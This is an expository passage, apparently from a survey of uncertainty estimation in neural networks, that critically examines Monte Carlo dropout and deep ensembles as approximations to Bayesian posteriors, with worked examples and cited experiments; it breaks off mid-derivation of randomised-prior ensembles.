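Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on ten standard regression datasets, using small networks with 50 hidden units. They compared it with Graves's variational inference and with probabilistic backpropagation, a newer way to fit a distribution over the weights. One of their measures was test log likelihood, the average log of the probability density that a method assigns to the correct answers. It rewards predictions that are accurate and about as uncertain as they should be. Dropout scored highest on all ten datasets. On Boston Housing, which has 506 examples, dropout scored −2.46, probabilistic backpropagation −2.57 and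 variational inference −2.90. The same network without dropout scored −2.59, so dropout raised the density of a typical correct answer by about 14%.

These results are better evidence for the predictions than for the spread. The log likelihood depends on the whole predictive distribution, including the constant noise variance $1/\tau$, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on held-out examples. They also used very low dropout rates (the probability $1-p$ of removing a unit) of 0.05 and 0.005. At the lower rate, all 50 hidden units are kept in about 78% of passes, so the passes differ very little.

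Gal and Ghahramani also examined the spread itself, by training larger networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extending the predictions beyond the training data. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far from the data, the ordinary network's prediction was clearly wrong and came with no indication of uncertainty. The average of the passes through a dropout network with ReLU units was also wrong, but the passes varied more there, as did the predictions of a Gaussian process. The spread stayed bounded when the network used tanh units, whose outputs level off.

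The spread of a dropout network's predictions can widen for reasons other than a lack of data. Far from the origin, a ReLU network is close to linear, and different dropout masks give it different slopes, so the predictions diverge there regardless of where the data are. A gap in the middle of the data is a harder test of whether the spread reflects missing data.

Gal and Ghahramani also tried dropout in a simulated world where an agent earns rewards by reaching red circles and loses them by reaching green ones. The standard agent took the action with the highest estimated reward, except for some random moves. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling, choosing the action that looked best in one random draw from the posterior. Each draw was a single dropout pass. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard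 agent needed 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, because it was still making random moves.

### A spread that does not shrink

An agent that sampled from an exact posterior would explore less as it learned more. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that dropout with a fixed rate can't be relied on to reduce exploration this way. They considered a training loss that averages over the examples and adds a fixed penalty. Copying every example a thousand times doesn't change this loss, so the trained network and its spread stay the same. A Bayesian with a thousand times as many independent observations would be much more certain.

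A model with one weight shows that the spread of dropout predictions can stay the same as data accumulates, while the exact posterior narrows. Suppose the weight's true value is 1, every input is 1, and the outcomes have an average of 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dropout keeps the weight with probability 0.5, and weight decay is negligible. Passes that remove the weight predict 0 whatever its value, so training fits only the passes that keep it and sets the weight to 1. Half the passes then predict 1 and the other half 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 at any sample size. With a flat prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000.

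The average prediction in this example is also wrong, at 0.5 instead of 1. Both errors get smaller in a wider model. Suppose that $d$ units make equal contributions to the prediction. With keep probability $p$, the best trained weights give

$$\text{mean}=\frac{dp}{1+p(d-1)},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sqrt{dp(1-p)}}{1+p(d-1)}.$$

With $p=0.5$, the results are:

| Units | Mean prediction | Standard deviation, at any sample size | Examples needed for the exact posterior to have this standard deviation |
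|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.099 | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.010 | about 10,000 |

So the width of the dropout network's spread depends on the number of units, when it should depend on the number of examples. In a test with 100 units and 100 examples, the width would look almost perfect, but with 10,000 examples the same model's spread would be ten times too wide.

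Osband and colleagues hold the weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation makes it inversely proportional to the number of examples $N$. Even with that scaling, dropout's spread in the one-weight example still doesn't shrink as data accumulate. With a standard normal prior, the trained weight is $N/(N+1)$, so the spread grows from 0.25 after one example towards 0.5.

Osband and colleagues also show how this can affect decisions, using an agent that chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. If the agent uses dropout for Thompson sampling, some passes remove every unit that supports the better machine. With ten such units and a dropout rate of 0.5, this happens in about one pass in a thousand. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse machine at some minimum rate, however long it plays. With a reasonable approximation to the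 posterior, these mistakes would become steadily rarer.

### Learning the dropout rate

An obvious reply is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. In 2017, Gal, Hron and Kendall, in *Concrete Dropout*, explained why a fixed rate causes trouble: the network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and small weights fit the data badly. They proposed learning the rate by maximising the evidence lower bound. The KL term then consists of the weight decay derived earlier and a part that depends only on the rate. For a layer that receives $K$ inputs, this second part is

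$$-K\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so this part of the objective pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5. The log likelihood grows with the number of examples and that part doesn't, so with more data the fit matters more and the rate can fall.

Gradient descent can't adjust the rate directly, because a switch that is either 0 or 1 doesn't change smoothly with $p$. Gal and colleagues replaced it with

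$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is 0.1, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $p=0.5$, a draw of $u=0.6$ gives 0.98 and a draw of $u=0.3$ gives 0.0002. The result is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it has a gradient with respect to $p$.

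In the one-weight example with a standard normal prior, we can work out the best rate exactly, using ordinary switches. The odds of keeping the weight are $\exp\!\big(N^2/(2N+2)\big)$, and the standard deviations are:

| Examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.5 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00000000002 |

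If the dropout rate is learned, the spread eventually shrinks, but much faster than the posterior's. Removing the weight lowers the log likelihood by about half a nat per example, so the best dropout rate falls exponentially with the number of examples, while the posterior's standard deviation falls only as one over the square root of that number. Dropout allows only two values, zero and the trained weight, so it can't form a narrow bell curve around 1.

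Gal proved in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, that the best dropout rate in Bayesian linear regression goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. An exact posterior also narrows to a point in that limit, so the proof answers the complaint that dropout's uncertainty never vanishes. It doesn't show that the spread is right for any finite dataset. Osband and colleagues similarly point out that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference.

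The collapse is much slower in large networks, probably because many units do similar work and removing one has little effect. Gal and colleagues generated between 10 and 10,000 points from a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1, and trained networks with three layers of 1,024 hidden units. As the number of points grew, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4 at 10,000 points. The epistemic standard deviation also fell, and the estimate of the noise approached 1. The experiment had no exact posterior for comparison, so it confirms only that the spread falls with more data.

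On larger tasks, learned dropout rates did about as well as rates tuned by hand. When networks labelled every pixel of road scenes, they scored up to 67.4 for overlap with the correct regions using learned rates, 67.2 using a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without dropout. Learned rates have a clearer advantage when data keep arriving. As an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, the rates fell automatically, as did its epistemic uncertainty. Tuning the rates by hand would have required retraining the agent after every episode.

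The evidence lower bound isn't always a good guide to the dropout rate. *Deep Insights* describes networks for which a rate of 0.5 gave a higher bound than no dropout, but a worse test log likelihood. This happened with a noise precision of 10 but not with 20 or 50, and the two measures agreed again when the experiment was repeated with a thousand times as much data. Gal considers one possible explanation, that the rate is part of the model, as it is when dropout is part of the prior. Bounds for different rates would then be bounds on different quantities, so the highest bound need not identify the best rate.

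### Whether the spread widens where data are scarce

Even if the spread has the right average width, it could be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Suppose a model has two weights, each affecting predictions in a separate region of inputs, and all the data come from the first region. With a standard normal prior, the second weight has a standard deviation of 1 under the exact posterior, because the data provide no information about it. In dropout training, only weight decay acts on the second weight, so it shrinks to zero. Every dropout pass then predicts exactly zero in the region without data, while predictions still vary between passes in the region with data. The effect is rarely this strong in real networks, because their units usually affect many regions at once.

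Le Folgoc and colleagues studied a regression with ten weights that has a similar structure. Each prediction is a weighted sum of ten functions centred at regular intervals. Each mask deletes a subset of these functions, so the 1,024 possible curves are the fitted curve with different functions missing. None of them matches the true curve, which therefore has zero probability under dropout.

That finding is less damaging than it sounds, because 1,024 draws from the exact posterior would almost certainly miss the true curve too, and the KL divergence to them would also be infinite. Where the curves lie matters more. Deleting a function removes its contribution to the prediction, so the spread at an input depends on the size of the weights there and may have little to do with how well the data determine them. Le Folgoc and colleagues also fitted dropout to a two-dimensional posterior with two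 peaks. Dropout couldn't match the peaks, because training can freely choose only one of the points where dropout places probability.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, looked for misplaced confidence in a dropout network that classified MNIST digits. They trained a second network to compress each digit to two numbers and to turn any two numbers back into an image, then measured the dropout network's epistemic uncertainty across the resulting plane of images. The results were reasonable close to the training digits. Between neighbouring classes, where images were ambiguous but resembled the training data, total entropy was high and the epistemic term was low. But the plane also had "holes", regions far from the data where the images were essentially nonsense and the network still gave confident predictions, classifying one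 such image as a 2.

Smith and Gal think the holes arise because dropout captures the posterior only near one peak. They combined the passes of several dropout networks trained from different random starts, and some of the holes filled in. They note that nothing guarantees this combination captures the true posterior.

In their other experiment, they tried to detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, among photographs of cats and dogs. With 20 dropout passes, the epistemic term ranked an altered image above an unaltered one 73% of the time for one kind of attack and 56% for a weaker kind, where chance is 50%. For the first kind, total entropy did so only 7% of the time. So the disagreement between dropout passes gave useful information that the average prediction missed, at least for some attacks.

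Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, directly tested dropout on data with a gap in the middle. They drew 15, 50 or 150 training points from a wavy curve, leaving out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

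Both Bayesian models gave narrow ranges near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. Dropout's range had roughly the same width everywhere. More noise in the data widened dropout's range, but it was still no wider in the gap than elsewhere. In two dimensions, with training points surrounding an empty circle, the Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the circle, while dropout made large errors there with no increase in spread.

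Foong and colleagues' result that dropout's variance is convex doesn't explain this failure, because it covers only networks with one hidden layer. Some of the difference between the models may come from their priors, since the dropout network used ReLU units, the sampled network used tanh units and the Gaussian process had its own smoothness assumptions. Djupskås and colleagues also used a single dropout rate throughout, and they say further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method entirely. Still, two quite different Bayesian models both showed higher uncertainty in the gap, while dropout's spread didn't rise there.

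### Why the method may work anyway

Keeping dropout on at prediction time is hard to defend in theory as a way to sample from a posterior, but it often gives useful results. In benchmarks that rank many methods together, it is often not far behind the best.

One possible explanation for the spread's usefulness doesn't involve a posterior. Training data often include some noisy examples, and a network may learn to respond to noise with a catch-all prediction, such as the overall frequency of each class. Dropout heavily disturbs the network's internal signals, which could push some passes towards the same prediction. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and eight passes out of ten give one class a probability of 0.99 while the other two give it 0.1. The average is 0.81, a better forecast than 0.99 if the network is right about 80% of the time on such inputs. Dropout would then reduce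 overconfidence even if its spread had little to do with which weights the data support. Comparing dropout with weaker kinds of noise would help to test this, since they shouldn't trigger the catch-all prediction.

Another explanation treats dropout as an implicit bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new dataset from the original one with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the fitted models estimates how much the answer depends on which examples were in the data. In the one-weight example, the bootstrap gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000, which matches the flat-prior posterior. Osband and colleagues note that the bootstrap can work well as an approximate posterior, although people usually regard it as non-Bayesian.

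When Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, they compared it to an extreme form of bagging, which trains models on random selections of the examples and averages their predictions. A large network has so many possible masks that training rarely uses the same one twice, so each thinned network is trained on very few examples, often just one.

The thinned networks share their weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the average loss over all combinations of masks and examples. If training converges, it makes no difference which mask was paired with which example. Predictions still vary between passes because each pass drops different units, and this variation need not shrink with more data. A bootstrap's spread does shrink, because it comes from omitting and repeating examples.

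Training the networks separately removes this limitation. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the range of predictions widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much as it did for the Bayesian models. The results were even more similar when they trained the networks without dropout.

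## Deep ensembles and the argument that they approximate a posterior

Deep ensembles were first proposed as an alternative to Bayesian methods for estimating a network's uncertainty. Some researchers have since argued that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than many methods designed to do so, and one recent proof concludes that they perform it exactly.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, started from a doubt about dropout. Any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, and people often set the dropout rate without reference to the data. It therefore seemed more plausible to them that dropout works by averaging many networks that share weights, so they tried averaging networks that share nothing. Their recipe has four steps:

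1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Cross-entropy qualifies.
2. Make $M$ copies of the network with different random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, shuffled in its own random order.
4. Average the copies' predicted probabilities, giving each copy the same weight.

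They also added slightly altered training examples to smooth the predictions, but found that this step wasn't always necessary.

To predict a quantity, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$ for every input. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the $\mu_m$, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

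The first term is the average noise and the second is the disagreement between the networks. If two networks predict 2 and 4, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the total variance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

The bootstrap is a more traditional way to make the networks differ, but here it reduced performance. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Random initialisation and shuffling were enough to make the networks differ.

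On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. When networks trained on digits were tested on letters, the ensemble's predictions were appropriately spread out, while Monte Carlo dropout was confident about some of the letters. On the ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, the ensemble had a better log likelihood than dropout on eight and a larger squared error on eight, though many of the differences were small compared with the margins of error. The regression comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensembling, because the ensemble's networks learned a separate noise level for each input and the dropout networks used one level throughout.

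Averaging predictions also improves scores for a reason unrelated to posteriors. Suppose one network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. Their cross-entropy losses average 1.20, but the loss of their average prediction, 0.5, is only 0.69. The loss of the average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses, however the networks were trained. If an ensemble scores better than a single network, that is therefore weak evidence that it resembles a posterior.

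### Combining models or choosing between them

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected ensembles to do better than Bayesian averaging when the true model lies outside the class the network can represent. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right and spreads probability over several only because the data haven't yet identified it. They called this "soft model selection". An ensemble instead combines models, and the combination can be more powerful than any of its members.

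Wilson and Izmailov reply that this describes some ensembles but not deep ensembles. Each member of a deep ensemble is trained separately to fit all the data well. If the data come to favour one solution strongly, all the members should converge to it, and the ensemble should collapse as the posterior does. Wilson made the same point earlier in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020).

The earlier example of a misspecified model supports the reply. Half the outcomes lie near −3 and half near +3, and the model is a single normal distribution with an unknown mean. An equal mixture of two such models, centred at −3 and +3, would fit very well. But training any one copy by maximum likelihood gives a mean of 0, so averaging a hundred copies would give the same single normal distribution centred at 0. Finding the mixture would require training the members together or on different parts of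 the data. In a real network, separate runs can end at different compromises, and their average may be a function that no single network of that size computes. An average over the posterior has the same advantage.

### The Bayesian case

In their 2020 NeurIPS paper, Wilson and Izmailov argued that deep ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian averaging. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The posterior over a network's weights has many separate peaks, whose networks make different predictions.
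2. Training runs from different random starts end in different peaks.
3. The posterior predictive distribution depends more on how many peaks an approximation covers than on how accurately it represents the shape of each.
4. The solutions that training finds are typical of the posterior, so an equal average over them is reasonable.

If these hold, an average over a few runs should estimate the posterior predictive distribution well. The paper stresses that the goal is to compute an integral, which doesn't require posterior samples. When the average includes only five or ten networks, a second network that makes almost the same predictions as the first adds very little, even if both are exact draws from the posterior. The conclusion is thus a version of the prediction claim, and it is why ensembles rank ahead of variational methods on Wilson's spectrum.

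### Whether separate runs find different solutions

The first premise is trivially true in one sense, because swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 16 units therefore produces about 21 trillion copies of each peak, but these copies add nothing to an average of predictions. For this reason, *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) counted two solutions as different only if they computed different functions.

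The experiments in "Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" used three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and some of the tests were repeated on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared networks from separate runs with networks saved at different stages of one run, and measured how often each pair chose different classes. Networks from one run mostly agreed, while those from separate runs disagreed much more and had weight vectors almost at right angles. The random starting weights contributed more to these differences than the random order of the training examples.

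Fort and colleagues also drew networks from the neighbourhood of a single solution, to imitate methods that approximate one peak. They then showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Their measure of disagreement was the epistemic term of the entropy formula:

| Source of the networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
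| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with some correlations | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

Separate runs disagreed eleven times as much as draws with independent weights, and more than networks from a sampling method designed to visit several peaks in a single run. This is good evidence for the second premise. However, Fort and colleagues fitted their normal distributions to the last stages of ordinary training, whereas variational inference maximises the evidence lower bound. They also had no posterior to compare with, so the experiment can't show whether 0.384 is closer to the right amount of disagreement than 0.155.

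The peaks may also be less separate than assumed. The loss is high on the straight line between two solutions, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which it stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and found that the predictions change along the path. The good solutions may therefore form one winding ridge. An ensemble would still benefit from having members far apart on it, but the points in between could hold much of the posterior probability.

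### Whether the shape of a peak matters

Wilson and Izmailov tested the third premise on a small regression problem, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. The ensemble came closer to the reference as they added networks, up to 50, and its predictions spread out between clusters of data. A mean-field Gaussian was far too confident between the clusters, and drawing more networks from it hardly helped.

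But the mean-field Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior and also treats the weights as independent. Foong and colleagues' work suggests that the independence assumption can cause much of the error, because the linearised version of MacKay's normal approximation also covers a single peak but represented uncertainty between clusters of data far better. So on small regression problems, one peak can contain a lot of the relevant uncertainty.

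The shape of each peak also affects results on larger tasks. Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, fits a normal distribution around each of several separately trained solutions and draws 20 networks from each. It takes no more training time than a plain ensemble, and it clearly outperformed one on heavily blurred photographs. Fort and colleagues also found that sampling around each solution and training from several starts have complementary benefits. For a fixed small number of networks, though, their results favour separate training runs over sampling around each solution.

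### Whether equal weights are justified

The fourth premise has the least support. Wilson and Izmailov defend equal weights by arguing that different runs reach very similar losses and that the posterior has a similar shape around each solution. But even a small difference in average loss greatly changes the posterior density. If two networks' average losses on 50,000 examples differ by 0.001, their log likelihoods differ by 50 nats, so one has about $5\times10^{21}$ times the likelihood of the other. Small differences in shape also compound across dimensions, so a peak that is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume.

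Weighting five networks by the posterior probability of their peaks would therefore usually give nearly all the weight to one of them. That would be a poor use of an ensemble, because a large network has vastly more than five peaks and each member has to represent many that training didn't find. Equal weights are correct if training reaches each region of solutions with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. If training reaches a region twice as often as that, each network from the region should get half the weight. Wilson and Izmailov point out that stochastic gradient descent tends to find solutions in large basins. This makes rough proportionality plausible, but they don't prove it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested learning the weights, which might improve predictions but would give up the Bayesian interpretation.

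### Ensembles as a flow of distributions

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what an ensemble converges to. They start from the objective in Jewson's formula, which balances fit to the data against the KL divergence from the prior, but multiply the KL divergence by a constant $\lambda$. When $\lambda=1$, the posterior minimises this objective among all distributions $q$ on the weights. Wild and colleagues move the whole distribution downhill on the objective, without restricting $q$ to a family such as the mean-field Gaussians. They measure distance between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, and call the resulting path a gradient flow. One can follow the flow by treating $q$ as a cloud of moving particles, each representing one setting of the weights.

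With $\lambda=0$, each particle moves independently in the direction that reduces its own loss fastest. This is how people train a deep ensemble, apart from the size of the steps. With $\lambda=1$, each particle's loss also includes a penalty from the prior, and its movement includes random noise. The particles still move independently, and their distribution converges to the posterior over time.

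The only difference between this method and an ensemble trained with weight decay is the kicks. They come from the entropy of $q$, since the objective with $\lambda=1$ equals

$$\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)\big]-H[q].$$

An ensemble of MAP estimates minimises the first term but omits the second, which keeps a posterior spread out. Any remaining spread comes from members getting stuck in different local minima.

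Wild and colleagues' first theorem describes where they get stuck. Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of starting weights, $m_i$ a local minimum of the loss, and $\Theta_i$ its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to $m_i$. As training continues, the distribution of each member converges to

$$Q_\infty=\sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i},$$

where $\delta_{m_i}$ puts all its probability on $m_i$. The probability of a solution is thus the probability of starting in its basin. It doesn't depend on the solution's posterior probability, or even on whether the minimum is a good one. Adding members makes the average more precise, but it is an average over $Q_\infty$.

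The earlier example had a posterior with two equally probable peaks, one giving a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and the other 10%, so the correct prediction was 50%. If 80% of starting points lead to the first peak, a very large ensemble predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The theorem assumes a countable set of minima, while real networks usually have continuous sets of them, but Wild and colleagues note that the ensemble still depends on the starting distribution. They conclude that a deep ensemble is not "a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

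Wilson and Izmailov had already conceded that adding members doesn't produce convergence to the posterior, and their defence of the label "Bayesian" doesn't require it. But the dependence on starting weights creates a further problem, which shows up in the earlier model with two weights, each affecting its own region of inputs, and data from only the first region. With standard normal starting weights, and 100 examples whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviations of the predictions are:

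| Method | Region with data | Region without data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, standard normal prior | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

Without weight decay, training doesn't change the second weight, so each member keeps the random value it started with. The spread then matches the posterior's only because the starting distribution happens to equal the prior. Weight decay pulls the second weight to zero in every member, and the disagreement disappears. Wilson and Izmailov answer the complaint that ensembles have no prior by pointing out that weight decay is a prior, but in this example it removes all the epistemic uncertainty. They accept that ensembles make little sense when a posterior has a single peak, as it does here. The posteriors of large networks have many peaks, so the effect should be weaker there. The effect is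 also a reason to change the method, for example by adding a fixed random function to each member.

In practice, methods with better convergence guarantees don't clearly do better. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles on eight regression datasets with the version that has random kicks, and with a third version whose members also repel each other. The plain ensemble had the best log likelihood on three datasets, the version with kicks on three and the repulsive version on two. To explain this, they used each method to train 20 members on a toy loss with 2,000 minima, from the same starting points. The members ended in nearly the same places under all three methods. The kicks moved them around within a basin but almost never out of it. So when there are few members and many minima, the starting points largely determine the result, and the convergence guarantee has little practical effect.

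### An exact posterior with a prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite verdict by letting the prior vary. Empirical Bayes means choosing the prior with the help of the data, in this case by maximising the evidence

$$p_\pi(D)=\mathbb E_{\pi(w)}\big[p(D\mid w)\big]$$

over all possible priors $\pi$. The proof has three main steps:

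1. An average can't exceed the largest value averaged, so the evidence is highest when the prior puts all its probability on settings of the weights that maximise the likelihood.
2. All these settings have the same likelihood. Multiplying such a prior by the likelihood and rescaling therefore leaves it unchanged, so the posterior equals the prior.
3. If every member of an ensemble maximises the likelihood, the distribution that gives each member probability $1/M$ is one of these priors. It is also its own posterior, and the ensemble's average prediction is the exact posterior predictive distribution.

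For example, suppose the data have likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.005 under three settings of the weights. An equal prior over all three gives evidence of 0.015. Moving all the prior probability to the first two raises the evidence to 0.02, however that probability is divided between them, and observing the data doesn't change the division.

The proof is correct, and it doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed. But it establishes only an as-if claim, which is trivial for a single dataset, as noted earlier. The theorem adds that the prior also maximises the evidence. However, a prior that puts all its probability on one of the best networks also maximises the evidence, so by the same argument an ordinary network with no epistemic uncertainty performs exact Bayesian averaging. The theorem therefore can't explain why five networks are better than one, or why they should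 have equal weights. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good by this standard, and that such priors arguably "trivialize Bayesian inference".

The theorem also requires every member to reach the highest possible likelihood. Wild and colleagues show that members reach local minima, which may differ in loss. If the losses differ by even 0.001 per example on 50,000 examples, the exact posterior under the ensemble's prior puts practically all its probability on the member with the lowest loss. Weight decay also breaks the assumption, because it produces MAP estimates, which generally don't maximise the likelihood.

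A prior confined to a few points is also hard to use for further learning. Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2020), in *Beyond Discrete Support in Large-scale Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that new data cannot give probability to a weight setting that started with none. A Bayesian who held the ensemble's prior could respond to a second dataset only by reweighting the same five networks, even if all five fitted it badly. People who use ensembles would retrain them instead, which amounts to choosing a new prior.

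Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest that a very flexible prior learned from data may work better than the simple normal priors used in most Bayesian neural networks. This is plausible and could be tested with priors that concentrate near the best solutions without being confined to them. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the disagreement between ensemble members measures uncertainty correctly.

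### Disagreement among larger networks

Some evidence suggests that the disagreement measures something else. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied networks whose hidden units are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. When such a network has more units than training examples and no weight decay, they proved that the average of infinitely many trained copies is exactly the prediction of one infinitely wide network. Write $h(x)$ for one copy's prediction and $h_\infty(x)$ for the infinitely wide network's. The variance between copies is then

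$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)]=\mathbb E\big[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

The disagreement between ensemble members at an input measures how much we would expect the prediction to change if the network were much wider. Earlier analyses assumed that the units' outputs are normally distributed, in which case the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process. Realistic units don't satisfy this assumption. For example, a ReLU unit with three inputs has only three random weights, so its weighted sums at a dozen training points determine its output everywhere else. Dern and colleagues conclude that the variance generally has no Bayesian or frequentist interpretation.

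Real networks also train their hidden units, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But Dern and colleagues found a similar but less sharp pattern in fully trained networks on housing data. They also cite experiments on image classifiers by Abe and colleagues, in which an ensemble of four networks made predictions close to those of one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Abe and colleagues also found that a single larger network as accurate as an ensemble estimates uncertainty roughly as well. If so, much of the benefit of ensembles comes from better accuracy, and disagreement between members contributes less than people have assumed.

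Ensemble members also disagree less as they get larger. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained networks of increasing width on MNIST digits, and the epistemic term fell while accuracy stayed stable. This fits Christensen and colleagues' finding that the epistemic share of total uncertainty shrinks with size. An exact posterior wouldn't generally behave this way, because with a suitably scaled prior its predictions approach those of a Gaussian process as the network widens, and that process remains uncertain where data are missing.

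Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network is already an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. To illustrate this, Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers, put them in groups and treated each group's average as a single ensemble member. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, because averaging cancels differences between networks. For example, if the predictions of independent networks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages of groups of 16 have a standard deviation of 0.025. The networks within each group still disagree, and Kirsch recovered some of this hidden disagreement from single large networks, including modern image models, by splitting them into smaller ones. Kirsch notes that other explanations could fit the same results.

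Lower disagreement can still be useful for ranking inputs. In the MNIST experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though the average gap in disagreement between the two was smaller. In the experiment with groups, however, detection of unfamiliar images slowly got worse as the groups grew. A large ensemble's disagreement may therefore be usable for flagging the most unusual inputs, but it is harder to defend as a degree of belief when it depends on the width of the network.

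The original recipe is harder to apply to language models. Gillis and Trappenberg note that training compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of members, which is why five is still common. Training several large language models from scratch takes a great deal of compute, and fine-tuning one model several times takes less. With low-rank adaptation, all the members share the original weights, and the random starts affect only the small correction added to them. Fort and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such members to disagree less than separately trained models, although those results come from image classifiers. A direct test would compare fine-tuned copies of one model with separately trained models on questions the original model gets wrong.

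## Ensembles altered so that their members are posterior samples

Linear regression has an exact formula for the posterior, so we can calculate how far an ensemble's spread is from the correct one and how to correct it. Researchers have since applied the correction to neural networks, where it is no longer exact.

### What a plain ensemble leaves out

If the data determine all the weights of a linear model, the squared error has a single minimum, so the members of a plain ensemble all reach the same solution and have no spread. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, describe this as a failure of a simple sanity check.

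With more weights than observations, many settings fit perfectly, and the starting weights help determine which one training reaches. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the only observation is $y=1$ at the input (1, 1). Both weights affect the error equally, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount until their sum is 1. Their difference keeps its starting value. If the starting weights are independent and standard normal, then after training the difference has a variance of 2 across ensemble members and the sum has a variance of 0.

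With a standard normal prior and a noise-free observation, this is exactly the posterior. But if the noise has a variance of 1, the posterior variance of the sum is 0.67, while the ensemble's variance is still 0. As in the earlier example with two regions of inputs, the ensemble keeps the spread from its random initialisation only in directions the data don't constrain, and weight decay would remove that spread too.

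### Posterior samples from randomised training problems

The repair gives every member a slightly different problem to solve. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. For each member:

1. Draw a setting of the weights $\tilde w$ from the prior.
2. Draw a noise value $z_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for each observation, and add it to the target $y_i$.
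3. Find the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i+z_i-w^\top x_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\lVert w-\tilde w\rVert^2.$$

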